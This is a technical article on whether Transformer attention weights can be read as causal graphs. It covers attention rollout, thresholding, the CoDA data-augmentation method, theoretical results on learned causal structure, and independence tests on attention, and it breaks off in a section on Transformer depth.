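# Attention weights as evidence of causal influence

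## What attention weights are and what they might be evidence of

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for one of its inputs. It sets the input's share of a weighted sum, and the weights in each sum add up to 1. Most current language models compute such weights, as do many models that predict how a physical scene will develop. The weights are easy to extract, and they look like a record of what the network relied on. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of these networks, and mentioned as a side benefit that attention could make models easier to interpret. That suggestion later led to a long dispute. Researchers who model physical environments have gone further, taking a large weight on an object to mean that the object is a cause of what happens next. Whether this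 inference is sound depends on how the weights arise and on what "cause" means.

### From tokens to weights

A Transformer works on a list of tokens, each of which is a vector, or list of numbers. In a language model, a token stands for a word or part of a word. In a model of a physical scene, it usually stands for an object, and its numbers give properties such as position and speed. The network multiplies each token by matrices learned in training to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update a token, it compares that token's query with every token's key. The better a key matches, the more its token's value vector contributes to the result.

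For a query $q$, keys $k_1, \dots, k_N$ and value vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the computation is

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j v_j .$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, and $q \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query and the token's key, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores of long vectors from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into shares.

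Suppose three tokens have keys with four entries, and the dot products of those keys with a query are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are the single numbers 4, 2 and 1, the output is 3.24. The third token has the lowest score but still gets nine per cent of the weight. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so the softmax by itself gives every token some weight, however small. A weight of exactly zero requires something extra, such as the mask used by Vaswani and colleagues, which sets certain scores to minus infinity to stop a token from drawing on tokens later in the sequence.

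An attention head is a unit that does this computation with its own matrices. The original Transformer had eight heads in each layer and six layers in the part that reads the input, so that part computed 48 weights for every pair of tokens. Each layer also contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. Attention is therefore the only step at which information passes from one token to another, which is the best reason to take the weights seriously as evidence. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) chose the Transformer for their model of physical scenes partly because attention offers a natural way to control that flow.

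Attention weights are harder to interpret when layers are stacked. After the first layer, each token carries information from others, so one object can affect the prediction for a second through a third, even if no single layer links the two directly. The residual connection also copies each token's representation past the attention step and adds it to the result, so a token's own information gets through regardless of the weight the head gives that token.

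### Influence in the model and influence in the world

The statistical literature on causation defines influence by intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(*X* = *x*). In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define a feature as having no causal effect if the distribution of the outcome under do(*X* = *x*) is the same for every value *x*.

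Observing that *X* has the value *x* differs from setting it to *x*, because the observation also gives information about everything correlated with *X*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a function of two inputs that returns the first, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁. In their data both inputs are 0 or both are 1, each half the time. Observing the second input is therefore enough to predict the output perfectly, yet setting it by hand changes nothing. They then compute Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs by averaging what each one adds when it joins the others. Filling in the missing inputs by conditioning on the known ones gives the second input a Shapley value of 1/4 when both inputs are 1. Treating the known inputs as set by intervention gives it a value of 0. So a score that looks like a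 measure of influence can be positive for an input that has no influence.

Changing an input to a trained network and seeing whether the prediction changes tests influence in the model, while testing influence in the world requires changing the real object and seeing whether the real outcome changes. Janzing and colleagues formally distinguish an object's features from an algorithm's inputs for this reason. The inputs cause the output by construction, but in the world the predicted outcome may cause the features, as when a program predicts a disease from its symptoms. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds that changing one feature in the real world may change another, an effect that is lost when someone edits a single input and holds the rest fixed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a related distinction between attributions that fit the model and attributions that fit the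 data, and argues that the choice should depend on the intended use. Even attributions that fit the data may not identify causes, since data can contain correlations without causal influence.

A correct account of what influences a model's output can thus be wrong about what causes the outcome in the world. Suppose that two inputs always agree in the training data, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues, and that only the first is a cause in reality. A network that relies on the second fits the training data just as well, and a correct analysis of that network would identify the second input even though it is not a real cause.

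Measurements suggest that the gap is common in practice. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, trained plain networks with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state in eight simulated robot tasks. They then compared the derivatives of the simulator and the networks, which measure how much a small change in each current variable alters each next one. Many of the simulator's derivatives were zero in particular states. The networks had orders of magnitude fewer zeros, even when the researchers added the simulator's true derivatives to the training objective. These networks had no attention, so the result does not carry over to Transformers directly, but it shows that a network can predict motion while depending slightly on many variables that have no effect in the simulator.

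### Why the causal graph has to be local

A causal graph represents each variable as a node and has an arrow from one node to another where the first variable directly influences the second. In a scene that changes over time, the arrows run from the variables at one moment to the variables at the next. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) states that an arrow belongs in the graph if there is at least one setting of all the other variables at which changing the first variable changes the second. This rule is a problem because even a very unlikely setting is enough to add an arrow. The two arms of a robot can touch, so each gets an arrow to the other although they mostly move independently. On a billiard table, any ball may hit any other, so every ball gets an arrow to every other ball.

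A graph that has to hold in all states is therefore nearly fully connected, and it is of little use for finding out what caused a particular event. Pandaram and colleagues found such dense connections in the simulators they examined. They recorded a million steps per task and counted the pairs of variables whose derivative stayed at zero throughout. Four of the eight tasks had no such pairs among the state variables, and in the other four they made up between 5 and 19 per cent. In all eight tasks, every action variable affected every part of the next state at some point. The percentages are upper limits, because the recordings cover only the states that trained agents visited, and an influence absent there could appear elsewhere.

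The results differ within particular states. In a task where a robot finger spins an object, Pandaram and colleagues found many more zeros while the object turned freely than while the finger was pushing it. In another, where a ball hangs from a cup by a string, zeros were frequent when the string was slack and rare when it was taut.

A local causal graph shows which variables influence which in one particular state or a limited set of similar states. Pitis and colleagues, whose CoDA method reads such graphs from attention weights, build the graph by restricting every variable to that set and removing each arrow that no change within the set can activate. When a robot's two arms are far apart, for example, the graph splits into two separate parts. Lei and colleagues use the example of traffic, where all vehicles can influence one another at close range. When vehicle A makes vehicle B stop,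 the graph should have an arrow from A to B and none from the cars that are irrelevant at that moment. *Causal Process Models* (2025) takes the same view of physics and describes a system that adds an arrow between two objects only while they interact.

A claim that an object had no influence is always relative to a stated set of possible states. If the set is wide enough to include the rare collisions, the arrows return. The set can also be too narrow to work with. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that a collision in continuous time lasts only an instant, so it cannot fill a region of states of its own, although it can once a model divides time into steps.

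### The pusher, the block and the distant obstacle

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A pusher, a block and an obstacle sit on a line at positions 49, 50 and 20. The pusher moves two units to the right, and the block ends up at 52. The question is what caused the block to be at 52.

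Their two-dimensional simulation of the same task adds an action, which moves the pusher by up to one unit along each axis, and a target, which marks a place on the floor without obstructing anything. It has one obstacle instead of the original three, so there are five inputs (action, pusher, block, obstacle and target) and one outcome, the block's next position. The simulator records which objects interact, so the true causes are known at every step.

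| What happens | Causes of the block's next position |
|---|---|
| The pusher does not reach the block | block |
| The pusher moves the block freely | action, pusher, block |
| The pusher drives the block against the obstacle | action, pusher, block, obstacle |

The block's present position is always a cause of its next one, since an untouched block stays where it is. The target never affects where the block goes. By default, the pusher touches the block in less than a tenth of the steps. A pushed block that the obstacle stops completely looks the same afterwards as one that wasn't pushed, so a method that checks only whether the block moved will confuse the two.

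Chuck and colleagues ask three things of a correct answer. The first is invariance: the outcome stays the same when the variables judged not to be causes change within a stated set of states. Write $X$ for the supposed causes, $C$ for all the other variables and $f$ for the rule that produces the outcome. Then

$$f(x, c) = f(x, c')$$

must hold whenever both $(x, c)$ and $(x, c')$ lie in that set. In the free push, $X$ contains action, pusher and block. Keep these three as they are, put the target anywhere, and put the obstacle anywhere that is out of the block's way: the block still arrives at the same place. States with the obstacle in its path do not belong to the set. Had the answer named only pusher and block, invariance would fail, because a different action would have sent the block elsewhere or left it alone.

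Necessity requires that some change to the supposed cause would have changed the outcome. On the line, the pusher passes this test because if it had started at 40, it would have stopped at 42 and left the block at 50. But the test alone is very easy to pass. The obstacle passes too, even from three million metres away, because the block would not have reached 52 if the obstacle had stood at 51. Philosophers know this problem from a case in which flowers wither and the Queen of England could have watered them, but hardly anyone would list her among the causes of their death. Requiring invariance over a suitable set of states, together with preferring short lists of causes, excludes the distant obstacle.

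That preference is minimality, which means naming no more variables as causes than are needed. An answer that named all five inputs would satisfy invariance trivially, because no variable would be left to change, but it would still be a poor answer. Chuck and colleagues apply minimality to all states at once. They divide the states into sets, give each set its list of causes, and look for the division that gives the fewest listed causes, added up over all the states. In a miniature version with a single mover, an obstacle and twelve possible states, the division found by exhaustive search listed only the mover as a cause in ten states and both objects in the two where the obstacle was directly in the way. The total was 14 listed causes, compared with 24 if both objects were listed in every state.

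Favoring small sets of variables can also leave out relevant ones. When Chuck and colleagues removed a limit on how often changes to the unselected variables could alter the outcome, the search selected only one variable in each of the twelve states, and it attributed some unobstructed moves to the obstacle alone.

The three conditions (invariance, necessity and minimality) define causes in the world if $f$ is the physics of the scene, and causes in the model if $f$ is the function that a trained network computes. An attention weight is computed inside the network, so it can be evidence about causes in the model, and about causes in the world only if the network has learned the right dependences. We need to ask which of the three conditions a weight on the distant obstacle, zero or nonzero, can establish.

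## How a causal graph is read from attention weights

A trained Transformer computes a separate table of weights for every head in every layer, while a causal graph has a single yes or no for each pair of objects. Before anyone can ask what a weight on the distant obstacle establishes, all those tables have to become one graph. Researchers do this in six steps:

1. Train a model to predict the next state of the scene.
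2. Feed it one state and record the attention weights.
3. Combine the heads of each layer into one table.
4. Combine the layers.
5. Choose a threshold.
6. Draw an arrow wherever the combined weight exceeds the threshold.

Different ways of combining heads and layers, and different thresholds, can produce different graphs from the same network. The main example is CoDA (Counterfactual Data Augmentation), which Pitis and colleagues designed to generate extra training data for simulated robots and games.

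### From a scene to tables of weights

The model gets one token per object and one for the action, which makes five in the pushing task. Pitis and colleagues trained their Transformer to minimize the squared difference between the predicted next state and the real one. The model gets no labels showing which objects interact, so any match between its attention weights and the true causes is a by-product of learning to predict.

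Attention weights can only reveal an exchange between tokens, so it matters what each token contains. Robot simulators often list an object's position relative to the gripper among the object's own features. A model could then infer the gripper's position from the object's token alone, without giving the gripper's token any weight. When Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius repeated CoDA's procedure on a simulated robot arm in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they left relative positions out of both tokens.

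Given a single state, each head of the trained model produces an *N* × *N* table of attention weights. In the tables below, rows are the tokens that receive information and columns are the tokens that supply it, so each row sums to 1. (CoDA's notation puts the inputs in the rows.) The model doesn't predict the next action, so the final table omits the action's row, but it keeps the action's column because the action can influence objects. The resulting causal graph is local because the weights change with the state.

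### Combining the heads

CoDA skips this step because its Transformer has only one head per layer, but most Transformers have several. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the output of an attention block as the sum of its heads' outputs. Information about the obstacle can therefore reach the block through a single head, even if all the other heads give the obstacle no weight.

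This is a reason to draw an arrow whenever any one head gives an input enough weight. But a head that weights all *N* inputs equally will then support an arrow from each, unless the threshold is at least 1/*N*. Chuck and colleagues report that many multilayer attention models have such heads.

Averaging the heads is the more common choice. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) does this for simplicity, and *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) averages the 12 heads in each layer of an image model. Averaging limits the effect of one uninformative head, but it can also hide an important one. If one head out of twelve puts a weight of 0.9 on the obstacle and the other eleven put none, the average is 0.075.

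The two methods agree on exact zeros, since an average of attention weights is zero only if every weight is zero, but they diverge once a threshold is applied. Averaging also counts all heads equally, although each head transforms the value vectors with its own matrices, so two heads with identical attention weights can contribute very different amounts to the output.

### Combining the layers

With two layers, the obstacle can also affect the block's prediction through the pusher. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) counts such routes by multiplying the weights along each path, then summing the products over all paths from the same input to the same output. This is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices, with the later layer on the left.

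A plain product of the attention matrices leaves out the residual connections. A layer with a residual connection computes *V* + *AV*, where *V* holds the tokens' representations and *A* the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema therefore add the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and halve the sum so that each row still adds up to 1. For *L* layers, the result is the path matrix

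$$P = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I .$$

They call this procedure attention rollout. An example with invented weights shows how much the identity can matter. Leave out the action and the target, and let the rows and columns stand for pusher, block and obstacle, in that order:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

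The middle row of the plain product $A_2 A_1$ gives the sources of the block's next position. Three paths lead there from the pusher, one through each token:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.57 .$$

The same calculation gives 0.26 for the block itself and 0.17 for the obstacle. With the identity included, the product expands to

$$P = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(A_2 A_1 + A_2 + A_1 + I\right),$$

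which counts the routes through both attention steps, the routes that bypass one of them, and the route that bypasses both. The block's row becomes 0.3175, 0.59 and 0.0925. The table compares these two results with two simpler options, which use only the last layer or average the layers.

| Way of combining the layers | Pusher | Block | Obstacle | Causes at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
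| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | block |
| Average of both layers | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | pusher, block |
| Plain product | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.17 | pusher |
| Product with identity | 0.3175 | 0.59 | 0.0925 | pusher, block |

If the scene is a free push, the correct answer among these three objects is the pusher and the block. The plain product drops the block's influence on itself because the block's token gives itself a weight of only 0.3 in layer 1, and layer 2 mostly passes on that mixture. A residual connection would have carried the block's position past the mixing, but the plain product doesn't count that route. Averaging the layers happens to give the right answer here, but it ignores paths that run through several tokens. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* prefers rollout for this reason.

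Most Transformers have residual connections, so for them the identity matrix should be added to each layer's attention matrix before the matrices are multiplied. CoDA multiplies the attention matrices without adding the identity. In their appendix, Pitis and colleagues write each block's output as a weighted sum of value vectors with no residual term, and if their network matches that formula, the plain product leaves out no residual path. Even then, an object can affect its own next state through its token's query, which sets the attention weights in its row, and the plain product may miss this effect. Adding the identity accounts for it too.

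Weighting the two halves of the sum equally is only a convention. In the network, the token's own representation and the attention output can differ greatly in size, and normalization and feed-forward layers then transform the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists these components and interprets rollout only as a summary of how attention passes information along.

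Pitis and colleagues based their product on derivatives. In an ordinary layer with weight matrix *W* and an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, a small change in an input changes an output by at most that change times the matching entry of |*W*|. By the chain rule, the product of these absolute matrices limits the effect across all layers. For the Transformer, they replace |*W*| with the attention weights and describe the result as an approximation. The true effect can exceed it because the network that computes the value vectors can magnify a change, and changing an input also shifts the attention weights. An input can therefore have a large effect even when its entry is small, but it has no local effect if no path connects it to the output, with the identity included.

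### Choosing a threshold

The softmax gives every token some weight, so without a threshold the graph would have an arrow between every pair. Pitis and colleagues used fixed thresholds. For Spriteworld, a simulation of colliding shapes on a flat canvas, they chose 0.05 after comparing the resulting graphs with the simulator's true graph on validation data. For a version of the video game Pong, they had no true graph, so they chose 0.02 because the results looked reasonable. They note that cross-validation would have been more principled, but the check they ran in Spriteworld requires the true graph, which people who read causes from attention usually don't have.

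How strict a fixed threshold is also depends on the number of tokens in the scene. Spriteworld has five tokens (four shapes and the action), so an equal share of attention would be 0.2, and a threshold of 0.05 is a quarter of that. With a hundred tokens, an equal share would be 0.01, and the same threshold would be five times that.

Setting the threshold at 1/*N* adjusts for this by counting an input as a cause only if it gets more than an equal share of the attention. But the weights in a row average exactly 1/*N*, so they cannot all exceed it. A 1/*N* threshold will therefore never identify every input as a cause, even when the pusher drives the block against the obstacle and all three objects matter.

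In the worked example, 1/*N* is 0.333. At that threshold, the product with identity gives only the block as a cause, because the pusher's value of 0.3175 is slightly too low. At a threshold of 0.1, the product with identity gives the pusher and the block, while the plain product gives all three objects. At 0.05, both products include the obstacle as a cause. The network and the scene are the same in every case.

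Applying the threshold to every row completes the graph. With the identity and a threshold of 0.3, the only entry above the threshold in the pusher's row and in the obstacle's row is the object's weight on itself. The final graph has an arrow from every object to itself and one from the pusher to the block. It has two unconnected parts, one containing the pusher and the block and the other containing only the obstacle.

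### What CoDA does with the graph

CoDA uses such splits. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from records of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. If the graph of a record splits into separate parts, each part developed independently of the others, so CoDA can replace one with the same part from another record.

Suppose the pusher moves the block to 52 in one record while the obstacle stands at 20. In another record, the obstacle stands at 80, also out of the way. Changing the obstacle's position in the first record from 20 to 80 gives an unobserved but physically possible push. If the second record instead had the obstacle at 51, with the pusher and block far away from it, the combined record would be impossible, because the obstacle would block the push but the copied outcome would still put the block at 52. CoDA therefore runs the Transformer on the combined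 state, reads a new graph, and discards the record unless the obstacle still forms a separate part. This check relies on the same attention weights, so if they don't reflect the collision, an impossible record enters the training data.

The method also requires each part to follow the same rules in both records. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one with an icy floor. Within either room, the floor never changes, so movement doesn't depend on its condition. But mixing records from both rooms would produce false data.

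If *n* records all split into the same *m* parts, the parts can be combined in up to *n*^*m* ways. Pitis and colleagues estimate that 2,000 Spriteworld records could yield as many as 1,600⁴, or about 6.5 trillion, combinations, because 80 per cent of the records involve no collision and split into four parts.

Some errors in the graph do not affect this use. A missing arrow from the block to itself does no harm, since CoDA always moves an object's present and next states together. A false arrow between two objects only removes some opportunities to swap them. A missing arrow between two objects is worse because it can create false records, so a low threshold is sensible for CoDA. But a low threshold is a problem for someone who wants to know what caused a particular event, because it leaves the distant obstacle on the list.

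### The reinforcement-learning results

In Spriteworld, the agent had to move one to four shapes to fixed targets. Pitis and colleagues first trained the Transformer on about 42,000 records of random actions, then used CoDA to enlarge the agent's experience roughly eightfold. The agent with attention-based graphs learned faster than the one without CoDA and stayed ahead throughout training, but an agent that used the simulator's true graphs always did best. These comparisons rest on three training runs each.

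In Pong, the agent learned from existing records and could not collect more. The table shows its mean success over ten runs, with one or three CoDA records added for each real one.

| Real records | Real data only | One CoDA record per real one | Three CoDA records per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

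The agent did better with 100,000 real records and three CoDA records for each than with 250,000 real records alone. Pitis and colleagues also used the same Transformer to generate records by predicting next states. With 250,000 real records, these generated records lowered the agent's success from 78.2 to 44.2. So a network can be a poor simulator and still supply a graph that is useful for recombining real data.

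In a third set of experiments, where a robot arm pushed a block and slid two pucks, the speed of learning roughly doubled. These experiments provide no evidence about attention, because their graphs came from a hand-written rule that treated objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent.

The gains in Spriteworld and Pong are indirect evidence that the attention-based graphs were right. In a test reported in the appendix, Pitis and colleagues trained a prediction model on 2,000 Spriteworld records and then enlarged the data by swapping objects at random, as if nothing ever collided. This helped a little, which they attribute to the randomness keeping the model from fitting its small training set too closely. Using the true graphs helped far more. Because an improvement in learning can come partly from more varied data, only a comparison with the true graph can show how many arrows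 are correct.

### Later methods and the word "causality"

Some later work kept CoDA's idea of recombining records but not its way of finding the graph. Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, extended this recombination to objects that share some of their causes, which CoDA could not separate. Their method takes the graph as given and treats learning it as a separate open problem. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, described CoDA's measure of influence as implicit and heuristic. They replaced it with one from Seitzer and colleagues, who had found in their own tests that CoDA's attention scores did no better than chance. The replacement measures how much the choice of action changes the predicted distribution of an object's next state, and is zero if the action makes no difference. It still needs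 a threshold, and the method is simpler because it assumes that objects rarely affect one another directly.

Other researchers use attention weights in models of objects without claiming to recover a causal graph of the physics. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, an agent that splits a camera image into object tokens. The paper defines the agent's awareness of causality as "token-level dependency (not in the context of causal inference)". This dependency is mainly between the objects and the agent's own decision, which STICA computes with one Transformer that selects actions and another that estimates future reward.

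STICA does not read causes from finished weights. In each of these Transformers a small network gives every object *k* a score *p*ₖ between 0 and 1 for how relevant it is to the decision. The agent multiplies the decision token's attention weight on that object by *p*ₖ and then rescales the row to add up to 1. For two objects *i* and *j*, the multiplier is

$$p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j),$$

so objects with similarly extreme scores exchange more information than a relevant and an irrelevant one. If the decision token starts with weights of 0.5 on itself and 0.3 and 0.2 on two objects with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the adjusted weights are about 0.63, 0.34 and 0.03.

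Removing this adjustment substantially lowered the agent's performance in two simulated tasks that involved pressing the correct button. Nishimoto and Matsubara display what the agent relies on by averaging the weights over the attention layers and projecting them onto the image. The complete agent's reward estimator gave nearly all its weight to the target object, while the version without the adjustment spread its weight over many objects. These images show what matters to the agent's decision. A green button can receive almost all the weight because pressing it brings a reward, even while it has no effect on how anything in the scene moves.

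## Where attention has matched the true causes

CoDA's learning gains did not measure how many of its arrows were correct. Checking the arrows directly requires data with known causes. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) generated such data as sequences from graphs they chose. They proved that, under certain conditions, training brings the attention weights of one layer very close to the graph. Their theorem is the strongest support so far for treating attention weights as evidence of causal influence.

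### Sequences with a hidden graph

Each sequence consists of *T* symbols from a small alphabet. A fixed graph gives each position at most one parent, which is an earlier position that it depends on. For each sequence, a program draws a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. It fills the positions without a parent from the table's long-run distribution, and every other position according to the parent's symbol. The last symbol is random, and the network must predict what would follow it under the same table.

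Every sequence uses the same graph but a new table, so the network has to store the graph in its trained parameters and estimate the table from the sequence it receives.

A two-layer Transformer can solve this task. In the first layer, each position gives all its weight to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second layer, the last position gives equal weight to every earlier position whose parent's symbol matches the last symbol, and averages the symbols at those positions. If the last symbol is B, and the earlier positions whose parents contain B hold C, C and A, the network predicts C with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. When every position's parent is the position just before it, this mechanism is an induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

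Only the first layer's weights match the graph. The second layer puts weight on C, C and A. Changing one of them would change the model's prediction, because they are evidence about the table, but none of them causes the next symbol, which depends only on the last symbol and the table. A path matrix would mix the two layers together.

### Why training favors the parent

The theorem covers a simplified version of this network. Its first-layer attention depends only on position, and its second layer compares only symbols. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer and then the second, using the exact average error over all possible sequences instead of a finite sample. They prove that the first-layer weight on the parent ends up at 1 − *O*(1/*T*), so the share left for all other positions shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by *T*. The result holds under these conditions:

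- Each position has at most one parent, which comes earlier in the sequence.
- The share of positions with a parent does not become negligible.
- Every symbol can follow every other with some minimum probability, and the parent's symbol makes a real difference to what follows.
- The random tables treat all symbols alike on average.
- The sequence is long enough for the size of the alphabet, and the graph doesn't branch too much.

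Nichani and colleagues' proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. At the start of training, each position spreads its weight equally over itself and all earlier positions. The training signal is then strongest for the earlier symbol that has the most mutual information with the current one. That is always the parent symbol, because every other earlier symbol is related to the current one only through the parent.

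Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and each position repeats its parent's symbol with probability 0.9, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The parent's training signal is then 0.8² = 0.64, and the grandparent's is 0.8³, or about 0.51. An earlier position with the same parent also gets 0.51, although it has no influence on the current position. Gradient descent raises the attention score of any position whose signal exceeds the row's weighted average and lowers the rest. As the parent gains weight, the average rises above the other positions' signals, and their scores fall.

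The training signal measures association, so positions that are only correlated with the current symbol also receive a strong signal. The weights match the causes because the parent receives the strongest signal and training concentrates the weight on one position. A final weight near 1 therefore identifies the parent but doesn't show how strongly the current symbol depends on it.

When a position has no parent, the training signal is close to zero for every candidate, so its attention weights stay near their starting values, about 1/*i* on each of the *i* available positions. At position 3, each weight is about 0.33, so a threshold of 0.3 would produce three false arrows.

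### Several parents and ordinary Transformers

In experiments, Nichani and colleagues dropped the simplifications and trained all the parameters of two-layer attention-only networks together. The first layer again came to resemble the graph. Over 20 random graphs with 20 positions each, the average weight on the true parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. If attention at the tenth position were spread equally, each weight would be 0.1.

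The researchers have no theorem for positions with several parents, but they describe a network that solves the task with a separate head for each parent. Networks trained on three such graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three, learned this solution. The researchers gave each network as many heads as each position had parents, and had to start training from small random values because identical heads would not have specialized. Each head contains only part of the graph, so recovering all of it requires looking at every head.

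Nichani and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer Transformer, with residual connections and a feed-forward network between the attention layers. Its first-layer attention weights, averaged over 1,024 sequences, again approximately matched the graph. In the random graph, however, positions without a parent appeared to put their weight on the first token of the sequence. A reader who didn't know the graph would mistake that token for a cause of all those positions.

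### Testing for independence instead of thresholding

In these networks, training itself separates the parent from symbols that are only indirectly related. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) try to make this separation after training, using a statistical test on the attention weights.

They start from a standard causal model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise:

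$$X = GX + \Lambda U \quad\Longrightarrow\quad X = (I - G)^{-1}\Lambda U .$$

The entry of $G$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the direct effect of variable $j$ on variable $i$, $U$ is the noise, and $\Lambda$ sets its size. Without feedback loops, the inverse $(I-G)^{-1}$ equals $I + G + G^2 + \dots$, which adds up the effects along every directed path, so it contains the total effects, direct plus indirect.

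An attention head's output has a similar form, $Z = AV$, where the matrix of attention weights $A$ mixes the tokens' value vectors $V$. If the value vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the covariance of the outputs is proportional to $AA^\top$. Rohekar and colleagues equate the output covariance with the covariance of $X$, so $A$ corresponds to $(I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ and $V$ corresponds to the noise.

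On this interpretation, an attention weight corresponds to a total effect, so thresholding the weights would draw an arrow wherever a path exists. The method instead calculates correlations from $AA^\top$ and then partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables remain related after accounting for others. If some partial correlation between two tokens is zero, the method draws no arrow between them.

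Suppose a pusher hits a block, which then hits a second block. The following invented weights, with zeros from a mask, fit that chain:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second block, in the bottom row, gives equal weight to the pusher and the first block, so no threshold can distinguish its direct cause from its indirect one. The correlations from $AA^\top$ are 0.707 between the pusher and the first block, 0.816 between the two blocks, and 0.577 between the pusher and the second block. The partial correlation between the pusher and the second block, given the first, is proportional to

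$$0.577 - 0.707 \times 0.816 = 0 .$$

The test correctly removes the arrow from the pusher to the second block. It cannot determine which way the remaining arrows point, because a chain running the other way would produce the same correlations. The method therefore returns a set of graphs that fit the tests, and it can mark places where there may be a hidden common cause. In a scene that changes over time, the order of events could determine many of the directions.

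Rohekar and colleagues prove that this set contains the true graph, given several assumptions. The network must have been trained on sequences generated by causal models, and each output vector in its last layer must identify its own input token. The data must also satisfy faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly and make causally related variables look independent. Errors in the network's predictions can produce errors in the graph.

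The assumption about the value vectors is harder to accept. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the independent columns of the value matrix and the central limit theorem. That theorem explains why sums tend toward a normal distribution, but it doesn't remove correlations between tokens. Their method uses the last layer, and by then the tokens have exchanged information in every earlier layer. They treat those earlier layers as supplying context for the noise terms, but this doesn't make the terms uncorrelated.

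Their experiments test whether the resulting graphs give better explanations. In film reviews classified by the language model BERT, they looked for a small set of words that, when masked, switches the classification between positive and negative. The table shows the average number of words needed, over 25,000 reviews for each length. The middle method adds a word only if it narrows the gap between the original classification and the runner-up.

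| Review length in tokens | Attention weights alone | Attention weights with a score check | Independence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

In one negative review, the independence tests selected "bad" and "but", while the methods based directly on weights selected "bad" and either "pizza" or "cinema". The tests had less of an advantage for a film recommender, where they gave a smaller set than the weights alone in about a quarter of sessions and a larger one in about a tenth.

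The tests did better on minimality, and the masking confirms influence in the model. These results do not show that the arrows are correct, because a film review has no true graph to compare them with.

### Othello and chess

Board games allow a more objective check, since the rules determine which moves are legal. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) extended the causal interpretation to GPT models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They trained the models on real Othello and chess games, in which the players were trying to win, and tested them on sequences of random legal moves. They also introduced a score for how confidently a causal structure can be recovered from a sequence's attention weights.

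The model was likely to produce a legal next move for sequences with a high confidence score. When it produced illegal moves, its attention also failed to capture a causal structure. This would be expected if the model relied on such a structure to follow the rules, but an unfamiliar position could also disrupt the attention weights and the choice of move independently. A legal move is also weak evidence that any individual arrow in the graph is correct, because a move can still be legal when the graph has several errors.

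### One layer or four

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, compared attention with the true causal graphs in Transformers of different depths. They simulated time series in which each variable depended on about three past values, and trained the Transformers to predict what comes next. The basic setting had ten variables and five time steps of history, or 50 tokens. The shallow network had one layer and the deep one had four, with four heads in each.

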